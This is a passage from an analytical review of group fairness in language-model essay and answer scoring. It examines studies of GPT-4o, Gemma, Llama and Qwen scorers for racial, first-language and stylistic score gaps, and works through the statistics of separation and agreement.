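The other groups fit this explanation less well. A reader who commented on The Hechinger Report's article calculated that GPT-4o's average was 73 percent of the human average for Black and Hispanic students and 77 percent for white students. Each group lost about 0.9 points, which implies human averages of roughly 3.3 and 3.9. The same straight line predicts losses of only about 0.77 points for Black and Hispanic students and about 0.97 for white students. GPT-4o may have been evenly harsh up to the middle of the scale and harsher above it, which would be compatible with separation. Or it may have scored Black and Hispanic students too low compared with white students who wrote equally well. The rounded figures are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, but they do show that the group with the largest raw loss may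 not be the one that a matched comparison would find at a disadvantage.

Older programs had erred in the other direction. According to the article, a BERT system from a 2021 competition gave Asian Americans higher scores than human raters did. A group's results with one scorer are therefore a poor guide to its results with another.

### The same model with scored examples

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o more help by including in the prompt the rubric, a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that raters had given each score. Most of the team work at the Learning Agency, an American education organisation that helped to build the collection from which they took about 5,200 unpublished essays. GPT-4o's average score was 3.10, and its average for each group was fairly close to the human average.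 Its scores still bunched at 3 and 4, and it gave no essay a 6.

The main analysis tested independence by comparing GPT-4o's average scores between groups, without using the human ratings. Asian and Pacific Islander students averaged 0.71 standard deviations higher than Black students, and the other differences were smaller: 0.34 for English learners, 0.38 for economic disadvantage and 0.08 for gender. None of these differences can establish bias, because the groups' essays may have differed in quality, and the human scores showed similar patterns.

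A second analysis compared GPT-4o's average with the raters' average in each group, which is close to the SMD check. The differences were statistically significant in every group except Asian and Pacific Islander students and American Indian and Alaska Native students. Burleigh and colleagues call all the differences small or negligible and conclude that bias was minimal. However, their threshold for a practically significant effect was half a standard deviation, while testing companies usually flag differences of 0.10 or 0.15, so an effect they call small could still fail a testing company's check.

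The scored examples probably made GPT-4o less harsh in general, but they may not explain why its particular harshness towards Asian Americans disappeared. The two tests used different essays, and top scores were much rarer in the second. According to the prompt, raters had given a 6 to only 0.61 percent of essays, or about 30 in 5,200, compared with 5.6 percent in the ETS sample. Withholding about 30 top scores would hardly change any group's average.

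Comparing averages also misses errors that cancel out within each group, which are likely when scores are bunched. Burleigh and colleagues warn against relying on mean differences alone and propose comparing Black and Asian students whose essays are equally good, which would test separation. Dylan Wiliam, commenting on the article, objected that the analysis assumes the human ratings are right, even though some studies have found that language models follow a rubric better. Matching students on human ratings would make the same assumption.

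Results like these also go out of date. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and newer models have replaced it. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* argues that an evaluation of one application cannot establish whether GPT-4o or Gemini is the better essay scorer in general, and proposes a common benchmark that would include essays with typical flaws.

### Eleven first languages in three bands

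*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) compares essays by speakers of different first languages that human raters had placed at a similar level. Gayed trained Google's Gemma 3, a language model with published weights, on 480 human-scored essays. Gemma then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages, on eight topics that were not in the training data. The public data give each essay's human score only as a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gemma put 78 percent of essays in the same band as the human raters, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70.

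In every band, Gemma scored essays by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers higher than essays by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers. The average difference was 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the band, but the effect on individual results could be large. Of the essays that ETS's raters had placed in the high band, Gemma placed 86 percent of the German speakers' essays there, compared with 52 percent of the Japanese speakers'. In the low band, it moved up about half of the essays by speakers of the European languages and a third of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

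This is a rough test of separation, with the human band in place of the true score. It assumes that essays in the same band are equally good. But 61.2 percent of the German speakers' essays are in the high band, compared with only 17.1 percent of the Japanese speakers'. The typical German essay in that band probably deserves a higher score than the typical Japanese one, because far more of the German essays are strong enough to be near 5. Gayed acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish such differences in quality from bias.

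The share of essays in each band allows an estimate of how much the broad bands matter. Of the European-language essays, 7 percent are in the low band, 49 percent in the medium band and 43 percent in the high band. For the East Asian languages, the figures are 15, 63 and 22 percent. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve that fits these shares, the average human score in the high band is about 4.4 for the European languages and 4.2 for the East Asian ones. Rating error makes the difference in true scores larger, since true scores tend to lie closer to the region's average than the ratings do. The last column of the table assumes a reliability of 0.8 for the human scores within each region.

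| Band | Gap in Gemma's scores | Expected gap in human scores | Expected gap in true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

On these assumptions, a scorer that followed true scores point for point and ignored first language would produce about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. Imperfect matching would explain the whole gap in the medium band only if the reliability were about 0.4, which is very low for scores that average at least two trained raters.

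The results for single languages also suggest that the bands are too broad. For each language, Gayed calculated an offset, which is how far its essays were, on average, from the mean of their band, in standard deviations. German had the highest offset, at +0.55, and Japanese and Korean the lowest, at −0.34. Across the 11 languages, the offsets correlated at 0.94 with the share of essays in the high band. Hindi had the second-highest share and an offset of +0.29, and Arabic had the second-lowest share and an offset of −0.24. A division into European and East Asian languages leaves out both. The number of training essays from each language had a much weaker correlation with the offsets (−0.43, not significant).

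Loose matching would produce a correlation of 0.94, but a biased scorer could too. Scorer A, in the section on testing separation, pulled each essay's score towards its group's average, and a model that had learned which turns of phrase go with higher ratings might do the same for first-language groups. The bands also cannot explain some of the differences between offsets. French and Spanish speakers have almost identical shares in all three bands, but their offsets are +0.32 and +0.11, a difference of about five times its standard error with 1,100 essays from each group.

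Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who trained GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection and tested it on 880 others. The model was more lenient than the raters towards all four language groups in the test, and most lenient towards German speakers (SMD = +0.29). This is in some ways better evidence of an effect of language. German speakers have the largest share of high-band essays of the four groups, so a model that treated everybody alike and pulled scores towards the middle would be least lenient towards them.

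Gayed suggests settling the question by obtaining ETS's original scores or having raters rescore a sample of the essays. Half-point scores would allow much closer matching, and a second, independent rating would provide the error variance required for errors-in-variables regression.

### The same answer in different styles

An experiment can avoid the matching problem by changing the wording of an answer but not its content. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two language models scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge the content and not to take points off for grammar, style or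 informal language.

These are the average numbers of points that the rewritten essays lost:

| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Only one of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Judging the quality of an argument separately from its wording is harder than recognising a correct algebra answer in any style.

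If content alone determines the true score, as the prompt required, these losses mean that equally good answers receive different scores, which would violate separation wherever groups differ in style. For example, if 40 percent of one group's essays and 10 percent of another's contained non-native phrasing, Llama's 1.35-point deduction would create an average gap of 0.30 × 1.35, or about 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, between groups whose arguments were equally good.

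The experiment included no real students, and 20 essays by three people are a narrow sample. Jadhav and colleagues also gave each question a single human score and did not have raters score the rewritten versions separately. Rewriting a careful argument in slang can make it vaguer, so part of the 1.90 points may reflect a real loss of quality. Most essay tests also score language, so some deduction for grammar would be correct on them. The analyst would then have to check whether the model deducts more than the raters do. Kucia and colleagues' results suggest that it often does for grammar and conventions.

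### Equal agreement in coding conversations

Testing companies would also like to use language models to score teamwork. The first step is coding, in which a rater assigns each message in a team chat to a category such as sharing information or acknowledging a partner. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, ETS researchers Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked whether GPT-4o codes messages equally well for different groups. They used 8,479 messages that 431 people had written in teams of four, on three tasks. Two people had coded every message into one of five categories.

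Categories have no average, so the SMD does not apply. Hao and colleagues instead used a logistic regression, similar to the one for DIF, to model whether GPT-4o agreed with the expert coder on each message. The regression accounts for similarity among messages from the same person or team, but it does not match people on proficiency. The criterion is therefore equal agreement, which is related to the overall score accuracy measure that Loukina and colleagues used in 2019. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) gives that measure as an example of a fairness metric for essay scoring.

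Agreement did not differ significantly by gender. The only significant difference by race was for Black participants in a negotiation task. The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for that task.

| Group | Two human coders | Expert and GPT-4o | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.488 | 0.605 | 1,795 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.435 | 253 |
| Hispanic | 0.405 | 0.572 | 106 |
| Asian | 0.634 | 0.476 | 176 |

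Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o generally codes consistently across groups. They attribute the result for Black participants to GPT-4o's unusually high agreement with the expert on white participants' messages, rather than to poor performance on Black participants' messages. GPT-4o did agree with the expert about as well as the second human coder did on Black participants' messages. But the human coders agreed with each other almost equally well for both groups, while GPT-4o agreed with the expert more on white participants' messages. If a company replaced the second coder with GPT-4o, only white participants would get more accurate codes, which is a difference in treatment whichever group is taken as the baseline.

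For Asian participants, GPT-4o agreed with the expert significantly less than the second human coder did (p = 0.020). Hao and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power, but chance is a better explanation. They made 16 such comparisons by race and should expect about one significant result even if GPT-4o were perfectly consistent. Low power makes real differences easy to miss, so it is a poor explanation for a difference that was found.

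Separation requires that messages belonging in the same category receive the same pattern of codes in each group, which equal agreement does not establish. Suppose GPT-4o miscodes 20 percent of the messages in each group. If most of its errors in one group code small talk as sharing information, and most of its errors in the other do the reverse, the first group will appear to collaborate better, although agreement is the same. Hao and colleagues considered comparing the groups' patterns of codes within each category, but their smaller groups had too few messages per category.

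### Scores that are less dependable for some responses

Accuracy can also vary with the quality of the response. Gurin Schleifer and Ariely (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that AI scorers did well on fully correct and fully incorrect answers but much worse on partly correct ones, while human raters agreed with one another equally well at every level. The drop was largest for language models given only a few scored examples and smallest for models trained on many answers to the task.

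Comparing a scorer's accuracy across levels of answer quality does not test separation, which compares groups of students at the same level of quality. A scorer that is less accurate on partly right answers could satisfy separation and still serve some groups worse. If a model scores 95 percent of the fully right and fully wrong answers correctly but only 70 percent of the partly right ones, a group with 20 percent partly right answers gets 90 percent correct scores, while a group with 60 percent gets 80. Gurin Schleifer and Ariely worry about this for students whose understanding is still developing. The remedy is a more accurate scorer, since adjusting scores by group would treat equally good answers differently.

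Two essays of the same quality may also differ in how much their scores depend on the choice of program. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, built 24 scoring programs by combining six pretrained language networks with four ways of turning their output into a score. Unlike GPT-4o, all were trained on human marks. The programs scored two essays by each of 300 people who had taken a Cambridge English exam. Gui then divided the essays into three classes by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their wording is, and calculated dependability. Dependability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the essays rather than the choice of program.

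With all 24 programs together, dependability was 0.88 for the most predictable essays, 0.87 for the middle group and 0.84 for the least predictable. The decline was small, but the unwanted share of the variation rose from about 12 to 16 percent. With a single program, which is what most users would have, the estimates were much lower, at 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38. The decline did not appear in the usual accuracy figures, since the average error was 1.63 or 1.64 points in every group.

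Gui has no data on groups either. The result still matters for separation, because if one group uses less predictable wording than another in equally good essays, that group's scores may be noisier.

The programs also changed in harshness from one year's exam to the next. They were trained on essays from 2000 and ranked test-takers on the 2001 exam about as consistently as before, but their scores shifted by 1.64 points on average, five times as much as the examiners' marks did. The size of the shift depended on how the program produced its score. A shift that affects everyone who takes the same exam does not harm separation. But if two groups mostly take different versions of an exam, the shift creates a gap between them, even if the program responds to nothing connected with group membership.

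A language model's scores also vary with its prompt. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 541 essays by children in grades 3 and 4, using a basic prompt, one with more context, and one with worked examples. Gui reports that they found prompt design affected both agreement with human scores and comparability across groups of students. A school that rewords its prompt after a fairness check therefore needs to repeat the check.
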